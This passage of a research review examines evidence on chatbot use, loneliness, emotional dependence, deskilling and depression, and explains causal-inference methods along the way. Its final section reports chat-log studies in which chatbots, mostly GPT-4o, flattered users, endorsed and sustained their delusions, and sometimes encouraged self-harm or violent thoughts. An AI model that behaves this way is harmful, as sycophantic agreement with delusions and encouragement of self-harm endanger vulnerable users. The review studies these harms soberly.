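| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No, narrowly |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after AI use resumed | −0.16 | Yes |

Going without AI had no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being. The effect on loneliness was half the size researchers usually call small, and well below the 0.3 standard deviations that Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect.

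The later figure for loneliness does not show that the benefit kept growing, because it comes from the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey and from a different statistical model. The daily reports give better evidence of growth, since the gaps between the groups in social interactions and time spent socialising both widened over the two weeks. What grew, however, was the effect of stopping AI use. People may take several days to get back into the habit of seeing others, even if AI had reduced their social contact from the first week they used it.

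Loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while the number of minutes people normally spent on AI each day made no difference. An effect that builds up over years of use could produce this pattern, but people who signed up early may also differ from later users in other ways.

In the two-week group, 41.5% said their social lives had improved, 42.3% reported little or no change, and 8.8% described a worse or mixed experience. About 8% said they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. In an exploratory analysis, people's social time and satisfaction after one week accounted for part of the later fall in loneliness, though this link is less certain than the effect of stopping.

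The trial is therefore good evidence that everyday AI use can displace human contact, at least among people like its participants. But this can happen without dependence. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of ringing a parent misses a conversation, whether or not they would find it hard to stop using ChatGPT.

The results give little sign of widespread withdrawal. Emotional state did not get worse on average, and 214 of the 263 people who completed the two weeks stayed off AI throughout. But the trial excluded anyone unwilling to stop for $40 a week, who may be the people most likely to be dependent. It also offered $80 for full compliance. The other 49 may have used AI because of a craving, out of habit or because they needed it for work.

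A break did not clearly change people's habits either. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, recorded use did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did scores for problematic use.

Participants knew which group they were in, which could have affected their answers about loneliness. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), perhaps because the one-day group's bonus was only $5.71. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for dropout. The extension could not record use of other AI assistants on participants' phones, so the researchers relied on people's own reports for these.

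### When a company changes or withdraws the chatbot

The same trial would be hard to run with people deeply attached to a companion. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* warns that even participants who meet a chatbot through a study may grieve when they lose access to it. Researchers have instead studied what happens when a company makes the change.

In February 2023, Replika stopped its chatbots from doing erotic roleplay, which had been a paid feature. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), the chatbots then answered sexual messages with "let's change the subject". About half of users considered themselves to be in a romantic relationship with their Replika. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users found colder.

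Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger about the loss also increased. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else".

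Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, in terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". A Harvard working paper quoted in *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) found that posts about mental health rose fivefold in the Replika forum after the update, but only from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts.

The timing makes it likely that the updates caused the reaction, but it is less clear what the reaction shows about dependence. People who post on these forums are probably keener users than most, and De Freitas suspects that some have fewer friends offline. Some of the anger may have come from customers losing something they had paid for. The study compared posts before and after each update but did not assess anyone clinically, so it cannot show how many people stayed distressed.

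The protest over GPT-4o raises the same problem of selection, because users who didn't mind losing the model had no reason to join. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the #Keep4o campaign, in which thousands of users demanded the model's return. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* reports that users in the study's 1,482 posts described the loss much as people describe the death of a friend.

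Grief shows that something mattered to a person, but not necessarily that the person was unhealthily dependent on it, since people also grieve for friends on whom they never depended in that way. The same doubt applies to the rising separation distress in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Some people respond to a disruption by leaving. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, describes a Norwegian interview study of 25 Replika users in which updates and glitches destroyed trust and led to grief, but also led people to give up the relationship.

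### Can people still do the task alone?

Loss of skill is easier to test than emotional dependence because researchers can set people a task without AI and mark the results. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 1,222 people. In the largest, participants took a short test on fractions and then worked through 11 problems, either alone or with GPT-5 available. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set everyone three more problems.

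People who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, while those who had worked alone solved 77% (*d* = −0.20). The AI users also skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), but this difference could be due to chance. An earlier version of the experiment found larger gaps in both measures, though its method of excluding weak participants may have exaggerated them.

The loss was concentrated among the 61% who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about as many as those who had worked alone. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

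The whole session took about 15 minutes, so the experiment shows an immediate effect, not a slow one. It also doesn't show that people lost a skill they had. Those who worked alone had practised on 11 problems while many of the others were copying answers, and this lack of practice could explain much of the gap.

Studies of doctors who use AI to examine the bowel provide evidence over longer periods. The AI marks possible polyps (growths on the bowel lining) on live video. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some in the three months before their clinics introduced it and some in the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the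 mix of patients could have contributed.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in Norway (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
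|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors kept none of the improvement they had made with AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. That range is consistent with a modest loss, but not one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69.

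The studies counted different kinds of polyp, which may explain part of the disagreement. Another possibility is that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients and had become less watchful without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had to readjust to working without it altogether. If so, the Polish result would reflect a reversible habit. Neither study tested unaided skill repeatedly while doctors were using AI, so neither can show whether a loss of skill grows with exposure.

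### How strong is the case for attachment and addiction?

Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues published the main sceptical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. Dolan explains that they judged 12 studies by stricter definitions than researchers often use. In psychology, an attachment bond involves wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them when distressed, drawing on their support to explore the world, and feeling distressed when separated. Addiction involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing it despite real harm. Enjoying a chatbot's company or using it for reassurance does not meet either definition.

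The finding that the 12 studies fell short of these definitions doesn't show that nobody is attached or addicted. The review team had also lost the records of its original search, had to check each source again, and does not claim to have found every relevant study. Still, other reviewers have reached similar views of the field. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, rated 16 of 22 empirical studies as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate.

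Individual accounts come closer to the strict definitions than the surveys do. *Alignment Is Not Enough* reports that some Replika users described turning to the app for comfort in distress and for encouragement to explore and grow, which are two of the four parts of an attachment bond. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three patterns in users' reports of addiction: escapist roleplay, artificial companionship and endless pursuit of information. Such accounts can show that some people feel unable to stop, but not how common this is.

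The young adults in the study by Milton and colleagues wrote about a different problem, which involved constant use, saving effort, and handing over their learning and decisions. One said they felt "almost helpless" facing a new problem without a chatbot, despite knowing they could learn without it. Only five of the 74 who felt dependent used chatbots for companionship. Their accounts suggest that a scale built around craving or love for a chatbot would overlook loss of confidence. The researchers did not test anyone's abilities, so the accounts don't show that these had declined.

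Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for signs of dependence in conversations instead of asking people about it. They labelled 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, leaving out roleplay-only conversations. They found at least one of 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations, and harm connected with the chatbot, such as distress at its replies, in 10.5%.

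The first figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a real companion and the most frequent was telling it about one's private life. Neither would count as dependence under the reviewers' definitions. In 16 conversations, users depended on the chatbot for emotional support, and in five they said they had no need to talk to other people. The behaviours were also unevenly spread, with five conversations containing 61% of the messages that showed them.

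Nguyen and colleagues found that overreliance and harm often occurred together. Part of this overlap comes from their definitions, because they counted "dependency" as a harm and emotional dependence as a form of overreliance.

Language models could detect 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well in test samples. They missed every example of the other two, having no need to talk to other people and returning compulsively to the chatbot. Compulsive return is the closest of the 14 to loss of control, but the researchers identified it only once and agreed about it less than about any other behaviour. Its rarity in the transcripts is weak evidence that it is rare in life, because recognising it requires knowing when people come back and whether they have tried to stay away. Only 63 participants' files had usable dates and times, and half of those covered less than three hours.

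## Does heavy use cause harm, or do people in difficulty use AI more?

Heavy chatbot users can end up lonelier than other people even if chatbots have no effect on anyone. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 300 are lonely. Chatbots appeal more to lonely people, so 40% of the lonely group become heavy users, compared with 20% of the rest. A year later, 70% of those who started out lonely are lonely, as are 10% of the others, regardless of how much they used a chatbot. About 38% of the heavy users are then lonely, compared with 25% of everyone else.

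| | Lonely at the start | Not lonely at the start | Lonely a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 heavy users | 120 | 140 | 98 (38%) |
| 740 other people | 180 | 560 | 182 (25%) |

A researcher who recorded only chatbot use and later loneliness would find a gap of 13 percentage points, entirely because lonely people were more likely to become heavy users. Epidemiologists call it reverse causation when the supposed outcome leads to the exposure.

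If the researcher had also asked about loneliness at the start, and the question measured it accurately, the gap would disappear when heavy users were compared with others separately among people who started out lonely and people who didn't. Suppose instead that the question put one person in five in the wrong group. Among people recorded as lonely at the start, 56% of heavy users and 44% of the others would then be lonely a year later. Across the whole sample, about 9 points of the 13-point gap would remain after the adjustment and would look like an effect of AI.

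### Surveys at a single date

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 people in April and May 2025. On a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, people who used AI daily scored 1.08 points higher than non-users, after adjustment for characteristics such as age and income. Those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher, so there was no sign that the difference grew with more frequent use. Heavier users also had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate symptoms. If 20% of non-users had such symptoms, about 24% of heavier users would.

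The survey cannot show whether AI use or depression came first. The same doubt applies to the link between voluntary use and worse outcomes in the four-week trial of 981 people.

Why people use a chatbot may matter more than how much they use it. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) reports a survey of 1,131 adult users of Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas. The approximately 12% who gave companionship as their main reason for using it had lower well-being than other users (β = −0.48), whereas more intensive use was associated with higher well-being (β = 0.27). β is the difference in well-being associated with a given difference in use, with the other measured factors held constant.

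Confiding in the chatbot followed a similar pattern. People who confided more had lower well-being if they used the chatbot mainly for companionship, but slightly higher well-being if they used it mainly for other reasons. This difference was not significant when the researchers identified companionship from users' descriptions of their relationship with a chatbot instead of their stated main reason for using it.

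People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship. We would expect this under reverse causation, and Zhang and colleagues say people with lower well-being may seek out AI companions and use them more intensely. The results cannot support the causal interpretation in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), because the researchers measured each person's well-being only once. Loneliness was also only one of six items in the well-being score.

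### Which comes first?

Measuring the same people twice makes it possible to test both directions. The usual method is a cross-lagged model, which consists of two equations:

later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier use

later use = *c* × earlier use + *d* × earlier loneliness

*b* should be positive if use makes people lonelier, and *d* should be positive if loneliness leads people to use AI more. Both can be true at once. In the invented group of 1,000, *d* would be positive and *b* would be zero if the survey measured loneliness accurately.

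Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *AI Technology panic*, surveyed the same 3,843 Chinese adolescents in the spring and autumn terms of 2022. Depression in spring predicted greater dependence on AI in autumn (β = 0.104), but dependence in spring did not significantly predict depression in autumn (β = 0.018). The results for anxiety were similar. Using AI to escape problems or avoid being alone accounted for part of the link from distress to dependence, but using it for fun or information did not.

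The second result does not prove that dependence is harmless. The reported *p*-value implies a margin of error from about −0.01 to 0.045, and Huang and colleagues class anything from 0.03 to 0.07 as a small effect in models of this kind. The researchers also collected most of the data before ChatGPT came out, and their definition of AI included voice assistants such as Siri. The share of adolescents they classed as dependent rose from 17% to 24% between the surveys, but they counted anyone whose average answer was above 2 on a scale from 1 to 4. Little research since then has updated these findings. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review from September 2026, describes longitudinal evidence among adolescents as "especially limited".

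The longest series of repeated surveys on chatbots and loneliness produced two different answers. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed adults in four Western countries for 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one of the four surveys and 979 completed all four. Each survey covered the previous four months. Between 26% and 30% of participants had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions, and average use did not change significantly over the year.

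When the researchers measured loneliness with one question about emotional isolation, isolated people tended to use chatbots more at the next survey, and greater use predicted more isolation at the survey after that. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted greater use, but use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

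Both results could be correct, because chatbots might make people feel more isolated for a while without changing their friendships or sense of belonging. A single question is also more sensitive to short-lived changes in mood than a broader scale, and it has more random error. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and caution against strong conclusions. Even if use does increase isolation, the effect might fade between surveys instead of building up.

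In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. When the researchers adjusted for earlier well-being and later use, intensity of use at the first survey did not directly predict later well-being (β = −0.03, *p* = 0.51). But people who used chatbots intensively at the second survey had lower well-being at that point and spent less time with other people in person. The researchers take this as support for the idea that sustained use lowers well-being by displacing human company.

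However, they measured later use, time with others and later well-being in the same survey, so they had to assume the order of the three. Someone might have fallen out with friends during the year, become unhappy and then turned to the chatbot. The trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks is better evidence of displacement because the researchers assigned the break at random.

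Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, used surveys from June 2024 to January 2025 to test whether AI use affects depression. In an emulated trial, researchers specify the randomised trial they would have liked to run and imitate it with existing data. Here, they treated people's reported use at the start as if it were the assigned condition, and weighted the groups to make them comparable. At follow-up, people who used AI at least several times a week scored 0.18 points lower on the depression questionnaire than people who used it less (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59).

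That interval excludes an average increase as large as the 1.08 points in the team's single survey. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the single survey compared daily users with non-users, but they fit the view that much of the association comes from who uses AI. A serious weakness is that only 16.3% of the original 19,099 participants returned for the follow-up.

| Study | Did earlier use predict later distress? | Did earlier distress predict later use? |
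|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Not significantly | Yes (use measured as dependence) |
| Folk and Dunn, one question on isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Folk and Dunn, broader social connection | Not significantly | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues, one-year follow-up | Not directly | Not reported |
| Perlis and colleagues, emulated trial | Not significantly | Not reported |

The evidence that distress leads to AI use is therefore more consistent than the evidence that AI use leads to distress.

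### Comparing people with themselves

A cross-lagged model can make a lasting difference between people look like an effect. Suppose Ana is usually at 8 on a ten-point loneliness scale and talks to a chatbot for ten hours a week, while Ben is usually at 2 and talks to one for two hours. Neither is changing. But a single survey measures loneliness imperfectly, so Ana's heavy use is further evidence that she is usually lonely, and it helps predict her next score even after the model accounts for her current one. This would appear in the results as an effect of use.

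A within-person comparison compares Ana with her own average. The question is whether her next loneliness score is above her usual 8 when she talks to the chatbot for 14 hours a week instead of her usual ten. Anything about Ana that stays the same, such as her temperament or upbringing, does not affect the comparison. Researchers normally need at least three surveys to separate stable differences between people from the ways chatbot use and loneliness affect each other over time, so two-wave studies like those of Huang and Zhang cannot do it.

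Events that change both chatbot use and loneliness remain a problem. A breakup could leave Ana lonelier and give her more free evenings to spend with a chatbot. Folk and Dunn therefore asked about breakups, moves and other major events. Hedrih reports that such events did not predict a later increase in chatbot use. This makes them a less likely explanation for the results, though a survey cannot cover everything that might happen to a person.

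Companies can follow users far more closely than survey researchers can. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and MIT, tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months. The group consisted of people who had been among the top 1,000 users of voice mode on a particular day. A language model labelled their conversations for signs of emotional use, such as seeking support or expressing affection, and no human read the conversations. For each person with at least 14 days of use, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations with each sign.

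Most people's lines were roughly flat or sloped downwards. A small share of people showed these signs increasingly often, and another small share showed them less often. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the model's behaviour or events in people's lives caused the increases. Some lines based on only a few weeks of conversations will also slope up or down by chance. People joined the group on an unusually busy day, so part of the downward trend could be a return to their normal habits.

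The labels describe what people talked about, not how they felt. The team also received 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from a random sample of other voice users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, but these were minority views in both groups. The questions were about how people saw ChatGPT, and people chose whether to answer the pop-up survey. The responses don't show whether heavy users were becoming lonelier.

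### When loneliness is both cause and result

The question is hardest to answer when using a chatbot makes someone lonelier and the loneliness then leads them to use it more. In that case, an estimate of the chatbot's effect will be wrong whether or not it adjusts for loneliness.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, none are lonely in January and half happen to be heavy AI users. Heavy use in January raises the chance of being lonely in February from 20% to 40%. In February, 80% of lonely people are heavy users, compared with 40% of the rest. By March, half of those who were lonely in February are depressed, as are 10% of the others. February use has no effect of its own on depression.

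The true effect of heavy use on depression comes entirely from making more people lonely. If everyone were a heavy user in both months, 40% would become lonely and 26% would end up depressed. If everyone were a light user, 20% would become lonely and 18% would end up depressed. Heavy use therefore raises the depression rate by 8 percentage points.

Comparing people who were heavy users in both months with people who were light users in both gives depression rates of 33% and 13%. This 20-point gap greatly overstates the harm from use, because lonely people were more likely to remain or become heavy users in February. Among people who were equally lonely in February, the gap is zero. January's use caused depression by making people lonelier, so holding loneliness constant removes that effect from the comparison.

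A marginal structural model deals with this by reweighting people instead of holding loneliness constant. Each person's weight is

weight = 1 / probability of the use they actually had, given their history.

Most lonely people were heavy users in February, so each lonely light user has to represent several others. The weights in the table cover only February because everyone had the same chance of heavy use in January.

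| Use in both months | Lonely in February? | People | Weight | Weighted number | Depressed in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Yes | 160 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 200 | 50% |
| Heavy | No | 120 | 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 | 300 | 10% |
| Light | Yes | 20 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 100 | 50% |
| Light | No | 240 | 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 | 400 | 10% |

In the weighted group, loneliness no longer affects who is a heavy user in February, but the extra loneliness caused by January's use remains. The depression rates are 26% and 18%, a difference of 8 percentage points, which is the true effect.

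*Comparison of Different Modeling Approaches for Prescription Opioid Use* (Kurteva, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2023) used this method to study 1,511 patients who filled an opioid prescription after leaving hospital in Montreal. A patient's health affects whether they keep taking opioids, and opioids also affect their health. Over the following year, 241 patients died or went to hospital with a problem that might have been related to opioids, such as a fracture or dizziness.

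Without adjustment, the rate of these events was 3.95 times as high while patients were taking opioids as while they were not. After weighting, it was 1.71 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.43). About three quarters of the apparent excess was therefore due to differences between patients or changes in their condition. The weights corrected for differences present when patients left hospital as well as later ones, so the drop does not show how much better weighting is than ordinary adjustment.

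The method depends on researchers measuring everything important that affects both use and the outcome. Kurteva and colleagues had insurance records of other medicines, illnesses and doctors, and updated the weights every ten days. A chatbot study would need similarly frequent data on loneliness, friendships and mental health. A survey every four months might miss how loneliness and use affect each other, because if loneliness rose and use followed within a week, both changes would appear in the same survey.

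Reweighting also requires that every kind of person have some chance of each level of use. If all the lonely people had become heavy users in February, there would have been no lonely light users to reweight. Very large weights are a milder form of the same problem, because the result then depends heavily on a few unusual people. Kurteva and colleagues capped their weights to limit that influence.

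### The users who leave

In a factory where dust damages the lungs, workers who start to cough may quit or move to an office job. After 20 years, the workers with the most exposure are those who could tolerate the dust, and they may look healthier than people who left early. Epidemiologists call this the healthy-worker survivor effect, which makes a harmful exposure look safer the longer people have had it.

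A survey of long-standing chatbot users could miss much of the harm if the people harmed are more likely to quit. Suppose heavy use makes 200 of 1,000 people lonelier, and half of those 200 stop using the chatbot, as do 10% of the other 800. Of the 820 remaining users, 100 (12%) were made lonelier, compared with 20% of the original group.

In a one-time survey of Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues, the half who had used it for more than a year had about the same well-being as newer users with similar patterns of use. This is one of the more reassuring findings about Character.AI, because if harm built up steadily and everyone stayed, the longest-standing users should have been worse off. But the survey included only current users, so it missed anyone who had felt worse and quit.

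The bias can also make an app look more harmful than it is. People who find new friends may no longer need a companion app, which would leave lonelier users behind. Dependence would have a similar effect, because people who felt worse would find it hard to leave. Researchers cannot tell which of these is happening unless they follow people who stop using the app.

The opioid study may contain an example. Among patients taking the same dose, the risk fell the longer they had taken opioids without a break. Kurteva and colleagues suggest that patients had become more tolerant of the drug, that those who did badly had dropped out of the long-term group, or both.

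People can also leave a study without giving up the chatbot. In the one-year follow-up, 743 of the 1,182 Character.AI users did not return, most of them because they were no longer active on the website that had recruited them. Compared with the average user, the odds of returning were about 37% lower for people one standard deviation higher in intensity of use, and about 27% lower for people one standard deviation higher in well-being. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the chance of returning, but no adjustment can correct for differences between those who returned and those who did not that the first survey did not measure.

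Of those who did return, 108 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers kept them in the main analysis and counted their use as zero, which is better than studying only the people who continued. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. These figures show a change over time in the same people, but they don't show how those who stopped had come to see their chatbots.

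Marginal structural models can reduce survivor bias, because leaving is another way health affects later exposure. They work poorly in studies of factory workers, since a worker who has left has no chance of further exposure. They may work better in studies of chatbot users, since someone who deletes an app can install it again.

### Lessons from research on screens

Researchers had a similar argument about screens and social media. People who used them more often reported lower well-being, but the average association was small and depended on how researchers defined use, which questions they used to measure well-being, and which other factors they adjusted for.

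Five measures of well-being, three definitions of heavy use and four sets of adjustments give 60 possible analyses. If AI had no effect and the analyses were independent, about three would still reach the usual threshold for significance. A researcher who reported only those three would seem to have found consistent harm. Running every reasonable combination and publishing all the results lets readers see when a finding depends on such selection.

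In studies of chatbots, results have depended on the measure used. In the survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, more intense use was associated with higher well-being when researchers classified companionship from survey answers. When they classified it from donated chats, which were available for only 237 people, the association was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* describes similarly mixed results from long-term research on other kinds of digital dependence, including studies in which smartphone addiction and depression each predicted the other.

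A small average effect does not rule out harm to some people. In the emulated trial, the confidence interval included an average rise of 0.59 points in depression scores. That average would result if one frequent user in 20 got worse by about 12 points, enough to go from no symptoms to moderate depression, and nobody else changed. Perlis and colleagues looked for groups that responded differently and found no significant evidence of any. But they could detect only groups identifiable from the survey answers, and they say they cannot exclude harm to vulnerable people.

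Other studies suggest that chatbot use may affect people differently. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness, while personality, social network size and problematic use did. They identified seven types of user, some of whom seemed to benefit and others to be at risk. In OpenAI's logs, most heavy users almost never showed most of the signs of emotional use, while a few showed them in more than half of their conversations.

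Anyone can make the argument about hidden groups after a null result, so researchers should test it by naming the group in advance and comparing it with everyone else. People with few close ties are an obvious candidate. In the paper, intense chatbot use went with higher well-being, and more strongly so among people with small social networks (a coefficient of about 0.36 at one standard deviation below the average network size, compared with 0.14 at one above), although Stanford HAI reports that it went with poor well-being in this group. The association between companionship use and lower well-being did not differ significantly with network size, but the margin of error was wide enough to allow a moderate difference in either direction.

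## What can case reports and chat logs show about severe harm?

Case reports and chat logs can show what severe harm looks like and how a conversation developed around it, but not how common the harm is, and they rarely show whether the chatbot caused it. Researchers still depend on them because psychosis and suicide are too rare to appear reliably in trials.

### Why trials miss rare harm

If a trial follows 2,000 people and none of them comes to severe harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per 1,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − 0.0015)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at about 3/*n* when none of *n* people comes to harm.

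ChatGPT has more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). A rate of 1.5 per 1,000 would mean more than 1.5 million people.

Short trials make the problem worse. If 30 in every 100,000 adults had a first psychotic episode each year (a round figure for illustration), there would be, on average, one case in every 20 month-long trials of 2,000 people. If chatbots doubled the risk, there would be one case in every ten trials.

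### People who came forward

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people sent between August 2025 and February 2026 through a web form run by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. Users sent 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others sent 90.

Pairs of raters with clinical experience found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 of the 185 reports. In 50 of these, they found that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Across all 185 reports, hospital admission came up in 39, job loss in 31 and death by suicide in four. The researchers could not verify diagnoses, and the raters' agreement about who had delusions was only moderate. Morrin and colleagues describe the work as preliminary signal detection, which cannot establish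 prevalence or cause.

The harms reported also depend on who filled in the form. Isolation appeared in 31% of users' own reports and 84% of reports by other people, whose form asked about it directly. Loss of insight appeared in 22% of users' own reports and 60% of those by other people. Users in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, or families may write in only when the situation is very bad.

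The median length of chatbot use was 12 months, but only 64 reports gave a length, and 59 of those came from users themselves. Morrin and colleagues suggest that risk may emerge over sustained use, but the median is weak evidence for this. It doesn't measure the time from first use to first symptom. There is also no comparison group, and users who came to no harm might have used chatbots for about as long.

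In most of the 86 reports that included a date for the harm, it began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released the overly flattering version of GPT-4o and let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. But the number of users was also growing, and the form opened in August 2025, so people would naturally have reported recent events.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected chat logs from 19 people recruited through the same support group, an online survey and referrals from journalists. The logs contained 391,562 messages, about 81% of them in conversations with GPT-4o. The researchers used a language model to label each message for 28 features, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming that the chatbot was sentient.

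More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often the chatbot encouraged these thoughts, 17% and 33.3%. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

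The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so everyone in the sample had the outcome under study. Without logs from heavy users who stayed well, nobody can tell whether the 70% figure is unusual or typical of how GPT-4o talked to everyone. The results may also be out of date for some products. Transluce tested 77 model variants on simulated users and found in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis.

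According to Aarhus University's *New research*, a Danish study used health records rather than volunteers, searching those of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The researchers found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, most often by strengthening delusions. They also found 32 who used chatbots in ways that might help, such as for company or to understand their symptoms. These counts cannot show how common either outcome is, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. Mentions of harm rose over time, but the lead researcher thinks part of the increase came from greater awareness among staff.

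### Did the chatbot's agreement come first?

In the logs, the chatbot's agreement came both before and after users' delusional statements. Mehta and colleagues labelled each message in the same 19 people's conversations by whether it endorsed a delusion. They then tested whether one side's messages helped predict the other side's next messages, beyond what the other side's own history predicted. A message has to come before another to influence it, but earlier messages can help predict later ones without causing them.

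A model with influence in both directions fitted the logs much better than one in which chatbots only echoed users. The table shows how many turns by the influenced party it took for a message's influence to fall by half. The last column converts the average influence over the whole conversation into odds.

| Influence | Half faded after | Odds of endorsing a delusion |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 turns | 1.3 times as high |
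| Chatbot on user | 0.81 turns | 1.5 times as high |
| User on their own later messages | 2.40 turns | 1.5 times as high |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.52 turns | 3.0 times as high |

A delusional message from a user affected the chatbot strongly and immediately, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The largest influence was the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages, so once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep endorsing it.

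"Longer" here means a few messages. Even the most persistent influence was detectable for only about 17 messages, so the study provides evidence of build-up within conversations but not over weeks or months. Something outside the chat, such as several nights without sleep, could also have driven the user's messages. The labels also describe what users wrote, which may lag behind what they believed. In a check against human judgments, about a third of the user messages labelled as delusional were false alarms.

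Chat logs make some individual histories easier to follow. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. The log shows that the fiction came before the stated belief, but it cannot show what else was changing in the person's life.

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, reported rising delusion-related language over 34-turn conversations, but their users were simulated. A language model imitated real people, based on their Reddit posts from 2019, while talking to one of three other models. Delusion-related language increased when the imitated person had often posted in forums about experiences such as paranoia or hearing voices, but stayed level or declined when the person had posted only about subjects such as cooking or engineering.

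The score measured how closely a message resembled posts from the first group of forums, so a simulated user could score highly just by staying on the subject. The study also did not compare these messages with ones the same simulated user wrote without a chatbot's replies.

### A cause, or a setting for an illness already on its way?

These cases could mean that a chatbot can make someone ill who would otherwise have stayed well. They could also mean that the illness was already developing and the chatbot supplied the subject of the delusion, as radio and television did for earlier generations.

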